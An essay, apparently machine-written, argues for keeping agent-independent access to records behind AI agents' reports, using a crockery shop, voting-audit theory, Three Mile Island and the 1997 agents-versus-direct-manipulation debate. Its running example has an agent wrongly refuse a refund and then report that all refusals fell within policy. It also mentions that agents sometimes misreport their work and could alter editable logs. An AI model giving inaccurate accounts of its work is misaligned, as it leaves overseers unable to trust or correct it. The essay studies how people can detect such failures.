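# Keeping direct access to records when AI agents stand between people and their software

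## From opening the files to asking an agent

Most software that people use at work keeps records. A record is an entry that a person or program makes when something happens, such as a sale, a message, a meter reading or a new version of a file. For decades, people read records by opening them as files and tables or through a screen that a software company had designed. They can also ask an agent, an AI system that acts on their behalf and pursues a goal over several steps by calling other software. The user gives the agent a question or task in ordinary language, the agent reads and sometimes changes the records, and the user reads the agent's account of what it found and did.

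That account is much shorter than the records, and the agent chose what to include. What do people lose when they read only the account? Should they keep a way to open the records without going through the agent? Both questions arise in hospitals and banks, but they are easier to follow in a small business.

Suppose a woman runs an online shop selling crockery. Customers write in about late or broken goods, and each complaint becomes a row in a table of complaints and refunds. She used to answer the complaints herself. Now an agent answers them, decides on refunds under her rules, and sends her a report every Monday. Under one rule, the shop refunds a damaged item if the customer complains within 30 days of delivery. On 6 October a customer writes that his teapot arrived cracked. He ordered it on 1 September and received it on 9 September, so he is complaining 27 days after delivery and the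 shop owes him £42. The agent counts from the order date instead, gets 35 days, and refuses the refund.

### How an agent reaches the records

A chatbot mainly converses. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by what users can delegate to them. An agent can take on a task with many steps, open files, run commands and change documents. The two overlap in practice, since ChatGPT now uses outside software in about a fifth of its turns.

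An agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text and needs tools to do more. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines tools as functions that an agent can call, and sorts them by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email.

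In the shop, the surrounding software gives the model the customer's message, the owner's rules and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one tool and its inputs, such as the order-lookup tool and the number of the teapot order. The software carries out the call and passes the result back to the model, which then makes another call or stops. The teapot case might take three calls to look up the order, enter the refusal in the table and email the customer. The lookup returned both dates correctly, but the model chose the wrong one.

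Many tools rely on an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A courier's API, for example, takes a parcel number and returns a delivery date. It has no pages or buttons, because only programs use it. APIs differ between companies, and developers used to write a separate connection for each new data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a common standard to replace these connections. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whoever holds the data runs a small program called a server, which makes data and functions available to any AI application that follows the standard. The MCP documentation compares the protocol to a USB-C port, and its example uses include a company chatbot that connects to several databases so that staff can analyse data by chatting.

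### One refused refund in five forms

The fullest record of the refusal is a row in the shop's database. It holds the order date, the delivery date, the customer's message, the price, the decision ("refused") and the reason ("outside return period"). The maker of the shop software chose the columns, the customer wrote the message, the courier's system supplied the delivery date, and the agent entered the decision and the reason. An owner who reads the row can compare 9 September with 6 October, see that the reason is false and pay the customer. But if the software maker had left out the delivery date column, nobody could find the mistake from the table.

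Few shop owners read a database directly. They look at a screen that lists the rows, perhaps 25 to a page with the newest first. A designer chose which columns to show, so the delivery date may appear only after a click. The owner can still see that the shop refused a refund for a cracked teapot, wonder why, and click for details. She can also sort the list by decision and read the week's refusals one after another. The screen leaves out the same details for every customer, without anyone judging whether a particular refusal is worth showing.

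A dashboard is a screen of chosen figures and charts computed from many records. The owner's dashboard shows that the shop refused 12 of 120 refund requests this week, or 10%. Whoever set it up chose the measure and the period, and a formula calculates the figure. She can tell whether refusals are rising, but not whether any of them was wrong, because a mistaken refusal adds as much to the count as a correct one. If the figure links to the rows behind it, she can still open the teapot's record in a click or two.

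So the mistake was already hidden before any AI wrote about it, and shops had dashboards long before they had agents. But a dashboard uses the same formula every week, whereas the agent decides what to mention in each Monday report. It writes that it handled 120 requests, approved 108 and declined 12 that fell outside the return policy. The numbers are right, but the claim that all 12 fell outside the policy is false. The system that misread the dates also wrote the report, so it repeats the error when it explains the refusals. Unlike with a dashboard, the owner can ask whether any of the refusals were doubtful, and the agent may look again and find the teapot. It may also misread the dates a second time. Agents sometimes misreport what they did as well, which is a separate problem.

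In the fifth form, another agent condenses the first agent's report, along with those from the owner's stock and advertising agents, into a short briefing for her phone. The briefing has one line on complaints, which gives a normal week and a steady refund rate. The agent that wrote it never opened the table. It read only the first agent's report, where the twelve refusals were in line with policy and so did not seem worth mentioning. The owner learns only that no agent raised an alarm, and nothing in the briefing gives her a reason to look for the teapot. Chains like this one were still uncommon at the end of 2025, when *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 92.5% of the deployed agents it covered mainly served people rather than other agents or software.

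### Headless 360 and the spread of agents

Salesforce (2026) announced Headless 360 on 15 April 2026, opening with a question from co-founder Parker Harris: "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" Businesses use the company's software to keep customer records, including sales, contracts and support cases. Salesforce says that for 25 years, customer service workers opened a console, clicked into a case and updated its status by hand. Programmers call software "headless" when it runs without its own screen. Headless 360 makes the platform available through APIs, MCP tools and typed commands, so an agent can do the same work without a browser.

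Much of this already existed. On its developer blog, Salesforce (2026) counts more than 60 MCP tools and 220 commands, alongside over 4,000 existing APIs. Programmers had long used those APIs to work with the data through fixed sequences of steps, but an agent can now put together a sequence that no programmer wrote in advance. Screens used to enforce some of a company's rules, for example by greying out a button. The blog points out that once agents bypass the screen, those rules have to move into the database itself.

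The browser became optional for people. Salesforce uses that word in the product's FAQ, where it also assures customers that browser experiences "are not going away", so a shop on this platform could keep its list of complaints open all day. But the company puts more emphasis on bringing approvals and decisions to employees inside a chat, as cards and tiles that developers design and agents deliver. Its announcement includes an example similar to the teapot case, in which a customer service agent declines an out-of-policy refund and clearly explains the alternatives. The crockery shop's agent could have written the same kind of reply, and only the delivery date would show that the refund was actually within policy.

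On 19 August Salesforce (2026) extended the product so that employees can update sales records or fetch contracts from a conversation in Slack, the company's chat program. Earlier headless tools mostly queried customer data. The new ones also let agents transform the data and create calculated measures, so an agent can choose how to calculate a refusal rate as well as report it.

OpenAI's products have moved in the same direction. Codex began as a tool for programmers, and by June 2026 it had more than 5 million weekly users. About a fifth of them were knowledge workers who weren't programmers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and data analysis was among that group's fastest-growing tasks. In July the company added ChatGPT Work, an agent mode for office tasks. Together, the two passed 8 million weekly users within days, according to 董's article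 for a Chinese financial news site, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

These are large numbers but small shares of users. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, looked at everyone who had used either ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days up to June 2026. They found that 17.3% of people with accounts through an organisation had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts. In Stein's data on 177,436 public agent tools, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, so early users' agents increasingly change things as well as read them. But software development made up 90% of downloads, and a download does not prove that anyone ran the tool.

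McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses US Census Bureau data, puts the share of US businesses using AI of any kind at about 18% in April 2026. Retail is among the sectors that lag, so the crockery shop would be an early adopter. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, but McKinsey's respondents are probably keener on AI than most businesses. The 22% of them scaling up agents at smaller companies is higher than the share of US businesses using any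 AI.

*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the soundest figure for individuals, based on a probability sample of 1,106 employed adults surveyed in July 2026. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common of these tasks (7.1% of respondents), and record-keeping was third (5.3%). This is close to the shop owner's situation, but the survey counted every kind of AI and had no question about whether people still opened the records themselves.

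### Why people want agents to do it

Much office work consists of carrying information from one program to another. Goode (2026), in *Microsoft VP*, describes this switching as a "toggle tax" on companies and the employees who do it as "human middleware" between systems. If the shop owner settled complaints herself, then 120 times a week she would copy an order number out of an email, find the order, check the parcel on the courier's site and go back to the email to reply. Goode works for a company that sells agents, but the Epoch AI survey gives the claim some independent support. Workers reported saving time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, compared with 37% of those where it did part of the work. About one task in six took longer than before.

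People who use software directly also have to learn it. *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, an essay on the Mozilla.ai blog, objects that programs make people translate what they want into small operations, such as moving a card or adding a row, when they should be able to state the result they want. It treats slide decks and dashboards as views of something underneath, which an agent could maintain directly. This is persuasive for a slide deck but less so for the complaints table, because the teapot row is about as close to the event as the shop's data gets. The essay's design for future software still includes a display of what the agent changed, for a person to approve.

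A dense table is hard to use for someone with poor eyesight or an unsteady hand, and a spoken request avoids it. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed 102 marketed agents and found one broad class marketed as simplifying "the procedural and motor tasks" of operating an interface. Researchers were already debating this hope in 1997. Shome and colleagues then had 31 people try two commercial agents on simple tasks. Most succeeded and were impressed, but participants also struggled to work out what the agents could do and were overwhelmed by the number of messages they received. Agents have improved a great deal since that test, but users still have to learn what to ask for, even if they no longer have to learn the menus.

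An agent can answer questions nobody planned for, which even a better screen could not do. Suppose the owner wants to know whether teapots break more often with one courier than with the other, and whether customers who received a replacement ever came back. Her software has no page for that, and a programmer would charge her to build one. An agent that can read the orders, the complaints and the courier's data could answer in minutes. The head of a medical company that uses Salesforce praises the August release because the company's agents can now reach patient information without waiting for a purpose-built interface. Thompson (2026), in *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, goes further and declares the ready-made interface dead, arguing that AI will use computers and people will not. The adoption figures do not yet support this. In the courier example, though, the agent doesn't replace a screen,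 because there never was one. The rows behind its answer are still in the table, and the owner can look up a few of the broken teapots herself if she has kept a way to open it.

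## What unmediated access can mean

When the shop owner looks up a complaint about a cracked teapot, she reads a row of entries that other people and programs have already shaped. Something similar happens to every record, so no record can give unmediated access if "unmediated" means that nothing stands between a person and the facts.

### The objection that data are never raw

Geoffrey Bowker, who studies how scientists store information, wrote in 2005 that raw data is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea" and that data "should be cooked with care". Keith quotes the full sentence in *raw data should be carefully cooked*. Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013) takes its title from Bowker's phrase. In it, historians and other scholars examine how different fields have produced their data.

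In the introduction, Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson argue that data do not exist until someone picks them out of everything else that is going on. Someone must then sort them into classes. Suppose the shop's complaint form offers "late", "broken" and "other". A customer whose teapot came both late and cracked must choose one, and the count of breakages depends on the choice. Databases add another layer, because people can search them without knowing how the tables are organised. Gitelman and Jackson compare data to a photograph, which shows only what the photographer framed. Screens also frame what people see, and *AgentOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system designed around agents, criticises ordinary screens for obscuring the structured data underneath.

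In *Data Bite Man*, Ribes and Jackson (2013) describe joining a team of ecologists who have measured the chemistry of Baltimore's streams for more than a decade. On its weekly round of 16 sites, the team fills bottles and notes the water's height, temperature and smell on a paper sheet ("pickles and propane, 3", on a scale from 0 to 4). It also writes down the water's conductivity, but the database has no column for that reading. The stream sometimes shifts away from the sticks that measure its height, and the readings may be wrong for some time before anyone notices. People who download the public database don't see this fieldwork, the conductivity readings or the shifts in the stream.

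So no route leads to a record free of other people's choices, but some routes can still be better than others, and the collection's own studies support this. The Baltimore researchers count the paper sheets and a cold room full of old water samples as part of their archive, and they could retrieve a conductivity reading if they needed one. Daniel Rosenberg's chapter, *Data before the Fact*, gives an even clearer example. He searched a library of 136,000 eighteenth-century titles for the word "data" and got hits in at most 10,545 of them, or about 8%. When he examined the hits individually, he found that most were Latin, some were scanning errors, and one referred to a giant named King Data. His stricter count came closer to 2%. Although a publisher had chosen the books and a machine had scanned them, Rosenberg could still correct the total by opening them.

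In *on raw data*, an instrument scientist agrees that every instrument filters and converts its signal, but says the same instrument running the same software should give the same result on the same sample, whoever uses it. The owner's complaints screen has this consistency, which a newly composed report may lack.

### Four properties of a route to a record

A workable definition of unmediated access has to allow software between a person and a record and exclude only the agent. Unmediated access is therefore access to a record by a route whose content the agent does not write, select or have power to alter. The US Government Publishing Office offers an everyday example. According to *RADAR* (2026), it launched a preview of an MCP server that lets agents fetch documents from its certified repository, and it kept its existing website. Someone who doubts an agent's account of a government document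 can open the document on that website.

Routes to records differ in four ways that matter here. A route may follow fixed rules or deliver freshly generated text, give all the records or a selection, be independent of the agent or under its control, and lead to originals or copies. The case for direct access depends most on independence from the agent. It also requires completeness in a weaker sense and fixed rules mainly at the last step, but it does not require originals.

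When software displays records by fixed rules, the owner can learn its errors more easily. She soon knows that the delivery date is always behind a click, whereas an agent's report may mention borderline refusals one week and leave them out the next. Fixed rules don't guarantee accuracy, since a formula can be wrong for years and an agent can put false figures into a fixed template. But for access to be unmediated, the last step before the owner sees an entry has to reproduce it, not paraphrase it. A second agent that reads the table for her may give her a useful second opinion, but she still hasn't seen the record.

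Completeness matters because a selection can mislead even when every item in it is accurate. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on evidence in company audits, lets auditors examine specific items but forbids them to project the results onto the rest. If the agent shows the owner three of its 12 refusals and all three are sound, she has learned nothing about the other nine. She doesn't have to read every row, but she needs to choose which ones to read from a complete list. The approval cards that Salesforce delivers in chat don't allow this, because an agent decides which card to show and when.

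The clearest account of independence comes from research on voting. After 2002, many US polling places used machines that recorded and counted votes without any paper, so a software error could change the outcome and leave no trace. Rivest and Wack responded with a principle, software independence, under which an undetected error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, turned this into mathematics. Let E′ be a run of an election on faulty software, and let a be an audit that returns F (false) only if the outcome is wrong. In the stricter of their basic formulations, every such run must satisfy one of two conditions:

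- result(E′) is a result that the correct software could have produced, or
- a(E′) = F.

The shop's agent can take the place of the faulty software. It refused the teapot refund, which a correct agent would have paid, so the first condition fails. If the owner can only reread the Monday report, no audit available to her returns F, and the second condition fails too. If she can open the row and compare the delivery date with the date of the complaint, her audit returns F. If the row had no delivery date column, that audit would not return F, even with the same agent. Jamroga and colleagues stress that independence depends on which audits are available, and that an audit nobody can afford or legally carry out doesn't count. They also trust the auditing software, because anyone who doubts it could rewrite it from a public description. The owner likewise has to trust her shop software to display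 the row correctly.

The owner doesn't always need the original record. The PCAOB ranks original documents above copies because a copy is only as reliable as the controls over making and keeping it, and some laws define "original" and "raw data" in their own ways. But a nightly copy of the complaints table would show the owner the refusal as well as the live table does. If the agent can change the live table but not the copy, the copy is better evidence, though it may be a day old and the export may drop columns.

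### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the owner wants to find wrongful refusals, so she asks the agent to write a database query (an instruction that specifies which rows to return) and runs it herself in the shop software. The agent cannot alter the rows she sees, but it chose the condition that selects them. If the agent still counts from the order date, the query will select only refusals where the customer complained within 30 days of ordering. The database will correctly return nothing, and the owner will conclude that every refusal was sound. This fails the definition because the agent selected the rows. She can fix this by reading the condition and correcting it, or by removing it and listing all 12 refusals.

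A log that the agent can edit does not meet the definition either, even if the agent has never touched it, because the owner cannot tell an untouched log from an edited one by reading it. The execution log, in which the surrounding software lists the agent's tool calls and their results, is useful for checking the agent's report only if the agent cannot edit it. But the log may be a file in a folder where the agent has permission to change things, and an agent tidying the folder could shorten the log without intending to deceive. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) applies the same standard to elections, stating that even a paper voting system cannot produce convincing evidence unless it ensures that the paper trail is complete and intact. The owner could remove the agent's permission to edit the log, or make the log tamper-evident so that later changes leave a trace.

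Records that the agent itself created are harder to deal with. The decision and reason in the teapot's row are good evidence of what the agent decided, but no evidence that it decided correctly. Voting researchers know this problem from ballot-marking devices, which print a paper ballot after the voter has chosen on a screen. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, describe two ways to cheat. Malware in the scanner could change the electronic count, which a rigorous audit of the paper could expose. Malware in the printing device could change the ballots themselves, and then an audit would confirm the wrong result, so only the voter can notice the change, when the ballot is printed.

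The owner therefore has to judge each column of the table separately. The customer's message and the courier's delivery date can expose the agent's mistake, because the agent wrote neither. If the agent took complaints by phone and typed its own summary of each call into the message column, she could no longer rely on that column to reveal mistakes and would need a recording.

The fourth case involves no agent. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened as it should have, but it stuck open when it should have closed 13 seconds into the accident. A light on the control panel indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that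 the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The light had been installed about a year before, after an earlier incident in which the valve stuck open. According to the commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the total, and the core suffered severe damage.

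The light followed a fixed rule, and nobody selected or altered what it showed. It accurately recorded the command, but the operators needed a record of the valve's position. Auditors similarly separate the reliability of evidence from its relevance to a claim. A route can therefore meet the definition and still lead to the wrong record. In the shop, the table might show "refunded" as soon as the agent has sent a payment instruction. Only the payment company's records would show whether the money went out.

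Better evidence was available in the control room. Hot water was escaping through a drain pipe, and one emergency procedure treated a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor later recalled readings of around 230°F, while the recorded data reached 285°F. He and his crew, who were also dealing with more than 100 alarms, dismissed the readings because the pipe usually ran hot from a small leak and they expected some leftover heat. After the accident, investigators learned a good deal from a data recorder that regulations did not require. The reactor's supplier had installed it for the plant's start-up and never removed it.

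### The argument in five premises

The conclusion of the argument for access is that people who rely on an agent should keep an unmediated route to the records behind its reports. The argument depends on all five of its premises, which may hold in some settings, such as a hospital, but not in others, such as a crockery shop.

1. Summaries omit or misstate things that matter to decisions. An obvious reply is that leaving things out is the purpose of a summary. The owner delegated 120 complaints a week so that she wouldn't have to think about them, and most of what the report omits would change nothing she does. Misstatements may also become rarer as agents improve.

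2. A reader cannot tell from the summary alone what it omits or misstates. But readers bring knowledge of their own. An owner who usually sees four refusals a week would wonder about 12. She can also ask the agent for the doubtful cases, and its answer may be good enough. Auditors accept less from the people they audit, since PCAOB does not treat questions to a company's staff as sufficient evidence by themselves, but a shop owner need not meet an auditor's standard.

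3. An independent record would show the omission or error. The record may have the same gap as the summary, as with Baltimore's missing conductivity column, or the agent may have written the part that matters. Even a good record needs a reader who can interpret it. The operators at Three Mile Island had the pipe temperatures and explained them away.

4. Someone will look often enough. Jamroga and colleagues warn that the possibility of detecting an error does not mean that anyone will check. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, concluded that most voters can verify a printed ballot and most don't. In the experiment by Bernhard and colleagues, which had 241 participants, 40% reviewed their printed ballots and voters missed over 93% of the errors, according to MIT Technology Review's *New secure voting machines are still vulnerable*.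 How much checking is enough depends on the errors. If one of the 12 refusals is wrong every week and the owner opens three at random, she has a 25% chance of opening the wrong one in a given week and about a 68% chance over four weeks. She still has to recognise it.

5. The gain exceeds the cost in effort, upkeep, privacy and security. At two minutes a row, reading all 120 complaints would take the owner four hours a week, which may be most of the time the agent saves her. Someone has to maintain the screen or the nightly copy. The copy contains customers' names and addresses, and a thief could steal it. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) argues that people need portable copies of the data their devices gather, but also that every synchronised or backup copy needs equivalent protection. In the week of the teapot, the owner would be setting all of this against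 a refund of £42 and one customer's goodwill.

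## Working on the records directly and browsing them

Four hours a week is a lot of time to spend catching an occasional wrong refusal. But when the owner answered complaints herself, she read every row as part of the job and learned things about her couriers and crockery that she hadn't been looking for. The case for keeping the table open depends partly on how valuable that kind of reading is.

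### Direct manipulation

In the early 1980s many people still edited text by typing commands. A line editor showed one line at a time, and people might type UP 6 to move the cursor. Newer programs showed a whole page and let people go straight to a mistake and type over it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, noticed that users of the newer programs were unusually fond of them and tried to explain why in *Direct Manipulation* (1983).

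Shneiderman found the same features in page editors, the VisiCalc spreadsheet and video games, and called this style direct manipulation. The objects the user cares about stay on the screen, and the user points at them, moves them or presses labelled buttons instead of composing commands in the correct syntax. Each step is quick and easy to reverse, and its effect shows immediately. His favourite example was driving. A driver turns the wheel, sees the view through the windscreen change and corrects the turn. He thought many office programs worked as if the driver had to type LEFT 30 DEGREES and then type another command to find out where the car was.

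On her complaints screen, for example, the owner can click on the teapot's row, change "refused" to "refunded" and see the new entry appear. If she picked the wrong row, she can change it back, although recovering a payment would be harder.

Shneiderman explained direct manipulation by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Syntactic knowledge, such as which key deletes a character, is arbitrary and fades without practice. Semantic knowledge, such as what it takes to move a sentence to another paragraph, carries over between programs. Direct manipulation lets people rely mostly on semantic knowledge. In a later paper, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he argued that people understand such software because each action has a visible result in terms of their task. They can predict how it will respond, and they feel in control because they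 start every action and can undo it. He thought this control would also lead people to accept responsibility for their actions.

An agent also lets the owner work without syntax, since she can write to it in plain English. But it doesn't keep the complaints on screen, and she can't watch each refusal take effect.

The evidence in the 1983 paper is mixed. One study found that people took half as long with page editors as with line editors. In other experiments, people who had a detailed flowchart understood and corrected programs no better than people who had only the code. Shneiderman concluded that a picture's usefulness depends heavily on its content, and he warned that pictures can mislead. He also thought that experienced users would prefer a plain table of 50 document names to ten icons, which is encouraging for people who keep their records in tables.

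### The 1997 debate

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted software that acted without waiting for a click. Her group built agents that learned a user's interests and acted on them. One looked ahead through web links for pages its user might like, and another negotiated prices for second-hand CDs within limits set by its user. In a written statement in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller's *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (1997), she predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation". She and Shneiderman debated this at two conferences that year, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

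Maes argued that human attention is limited, so past a certain workload people have to delegate, as professors do to their students. Twenty years earlier, she said, everything on a computer was where its user had put it. Now computers were connected to a constantly changing web, most users had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of. She accepted that someone who never repairs a car will never learn about cars, but she wanted to learn about other things. Even a perfect interface for fixing her engine would not make her want to fix it. The shop owner might well feel the same about 120 complaints a week.

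Shneiderman wanted to put thousands of items on the screen at once and give people controls for narrowing them down. He showed a plot of 4,700 young offenders from a project with a juvenile justice department, with age on the horizontal axis and days until a decision on their treatment on the vertical axis. The rules allowed 25 days, and far more cases exceeded the limit than the department had anticipated. The plot also contained odd yellow lines, which his team took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that these young people all came from one county, had arrived on the same day and faced the same drug charge, because they had been arrested in drug busts. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that an eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

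That doubt is weaker now that agents can write their own queries, but his complaint about responsibility holds up better. He wrote that advocates of agents usually avoided the question of who is responsible for a failure, and that their designs rarely let users monitor what the agent was doing. Maes agreed in the debate that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she saw no difference between agents and other software in this respect.

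By the end, Maes and Shneiderman were close to agreement. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary. An agent uses an application much as a person does, so the application still needs a good interface, and users "need to be able to bypass the agent". Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as long as the same action always has the same result. His example was a car engine, which adjusts to the temperature without changing what turning the key does. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to what each of them studied. Shneiderman studied professionals with well-organised data, while she studied casual users of the disorganised web. The complaints table fits Shneiderman's work because its data is well organised, although the owner's lack of time fits Maes's. Maes had also chosen tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, did little harm,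 whereas the agent's mistake with the teapot cost a customer £42.

Shneiderman and Maes also disagreed about Firefly, an entertainment recommendation service that Maes had helped to found. Shneiderman praised its website as lovely direct manipulation and said he couldn't find any agents there. Maes replied that an agent was choosing the recommendations, but that no cartoon character represented it. So even when people can click on items directly, an agent may have chosen which items they see.

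### Horvitz's threshold for acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two approaches. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. His test program, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it and estimated whether the user would want to schedule a meeting. If so, it opened the ordinary calendar, filled in an appointment and left the user to correct and save it. When the email was vague, LookOut showed the most likely week, so even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right page.

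LookOut had to decide when to step in. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help, given the email. Let A stand for acting, G for the user wanting help, ¬ for "not", and *u* for the value of an outcome to the user. The expected values are:

- acting: *p*·*u*(A, G) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(A, ¬G)
- not acting: *p*·*u*(¬A, G) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(¬A, ¬G)

Acting and not acting have equal expected utility when the probability that the user wants help is *p*\*, and the software should act only above that threshold. If *b* is the benefit of wanted help, *u*(A, G) − *u*(¬A, G), and *c* is the harm of unwanted help, *u*(¬A, ¬G) − *u*(A, ¬G), then *p*\* = *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the harm equals the benefit, the software should act when it is more than 50% sure that the user wants help. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it should be more than 90% sure. LookOut could also ask the user before doing anything.

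The shop's agent could similarly prepare each refusal, open the row with both dates in view and wait for the owner to confirm. At two minutes each, 12 refusals would take her 24 minutes a week, and she could catch the teapot error before the customer received an email. She would not see the 108 approvals, where the agent might be paying people it shouldn't. The agent would also have to ask her to confirm every refusal, not just the ones it doubts, because it may be very confident even when it has counted from the wrong date.

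### What the owner finds by scrolling

Suppose the owner scrolls through the week's refusals and notices that all 12 parcels travelled with the slower of her two couriers. She had no question about couriers, but she can't see why the courier should affect whether a complaint is within the rules. She opens a few rows and finds that the agent has been counting the complaint period from the order date. A customer whose parcel takes eight days to arrive has only 22 days left to complain, compared with 29 if it arrives the next day, so the slow courier's customers are more likely to be wrongly refused.

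The owner found this strange only because she knew what was normal. If the slow courier delivers half the parcels that people complain about, and refusals have nothing to do with couriers, all 12 refusals would involve its parcels in about one week in 4,096. If it delivers 90% of them, that would happen in 28% of weeks. Someone who works in the table every day knows roughly what the courier's share is. If the owner stops reading the table, she may gradually lose the knowledge that lets her question the report.

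Missing records are harder to notice. If the complaint form broke on a Thursday, the agent would handle every complaint it received and report a quiet week. A list in date order would skip from Wednesday to Saturday, but only someone who expected complaints on Thursday and Friday would suspect a problem.

Information scientists call this kind of looking around exploratory search, as opposed to looking up a known item. Information foraging theory compares people looking for information to animals looking for food, and predicts that people will leave a source when it yields too little for the effort. So an owner whose rows are nearly always in order might soon stop scrolling through them, even if the rare find would be worth a lot to her.

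In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested whether having a question in mind stops people from finding other things in data. They gave students invented figures on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. One group was asked to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in average steps, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what they concluded. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla. Among 33 students, the odds of finding it were 4.8 times as high in the group without hypotheses (P = 0.034). Students with hypotheses often didn't draw the plot, because they could answer their questions without it. An owner who asks her agent for the refusal rate is in a similar position, since a correct answer gives her no reason to open the table.

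The experiment was small. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that a gorilla has nothing to do with health data. They also deny that anyone can look at data without expectations, since even "fishing expeditions require a net". The owner's scrolling supports them on this point, because she already knew a good deal when she looked at the table. Yanai and Lercher warn that exploration produces many false patterns. If she compares the refusals by 20 attributes, such as courier, product and town, she should expect about one of them to show a pattern that had a one-in-twenty chance of arising by coincidence. She has to check what she notices, as she did when she opened the rows.

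### Asking the agent for surprises

Perhaps the owner can also rely on the agent to notice patterns. Felin and colleagues describe a study in which 83% of expert radiologists missed a gorilla in lung scans, although it was 48 times the size of the nodules they were looking for. They would presumably have found it if someone had asked them to look for anything unusual. The owner could give her agent that instruction. It can compare refusals by every column in the table faster than she can open the table, and it will find the pattern if it compares them by courier.

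But an agent told to report surprises still has to work out which comparisons to make. In Yanai and Lercher's experiment, the students given hypotheses were also invited to report anything else, and they still did worse than the students without hypotheses. An agent may well do better than students, but it would need to know what is usual in this shop, which it can work out from past records if it has them. To notice the broken form, it would need to expect complaints on a Thursday. It might also need facts that aren't in any table, for example that the owner is about to renew the slow courier's contract and would want to know about anything odd about its parcels.

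The agent would also have to check its own work. If it relies on the reasons it entered, it will see only 12 late complaints and what looks like a coincidence. To find the mistake, it must go back to the delivery dates.

The agent then has to decide what is worth mentioning, which is Horvitz's problem again. Suppose a useless alert wastes one minute of the owner's time and a useful one saves her 19. The agent should then mention anything with more than a 5% chance of being useful. But an alert just above that threshold has almost a 95% chance of wasting her time, and after enough of those she may stop reading alerts. With a higher threshold, she would get fewer useless alerts but also miss more useful ones.

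Once the owner has found the courier pattern, the agent can watch for it better than she can, because it won't forget to compare refusals by courier every Monday if she sets it that task. In 1997, Maes suggested another way to share the work. She imagined an agent that highlighted films on Shneiderman's display without removing the rest. The shop's agent could highlight refusals that look unusual and leave the others in the list, where the owner might see something it had missed.

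### Learning from chatbots and from search

Most of the recent experiments concern the web. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a shift from choosing among a list of sources (navigation) to reading a single answer (synthesis). Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested how this affects learning. Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* reports that people who relied on AI summaries tended to gain shallower knowledge than people who used a standard Google search.

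The two ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the abstract, which appears in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), they argue that people learn less deeply from a summary, even when the core facts are the same, because it spares them the work of finding and combining sources. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes one experiment in which 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice written after AI searches less helpful and were less willing to follow it. But the writers' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and people with a personal stake might behave differently, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

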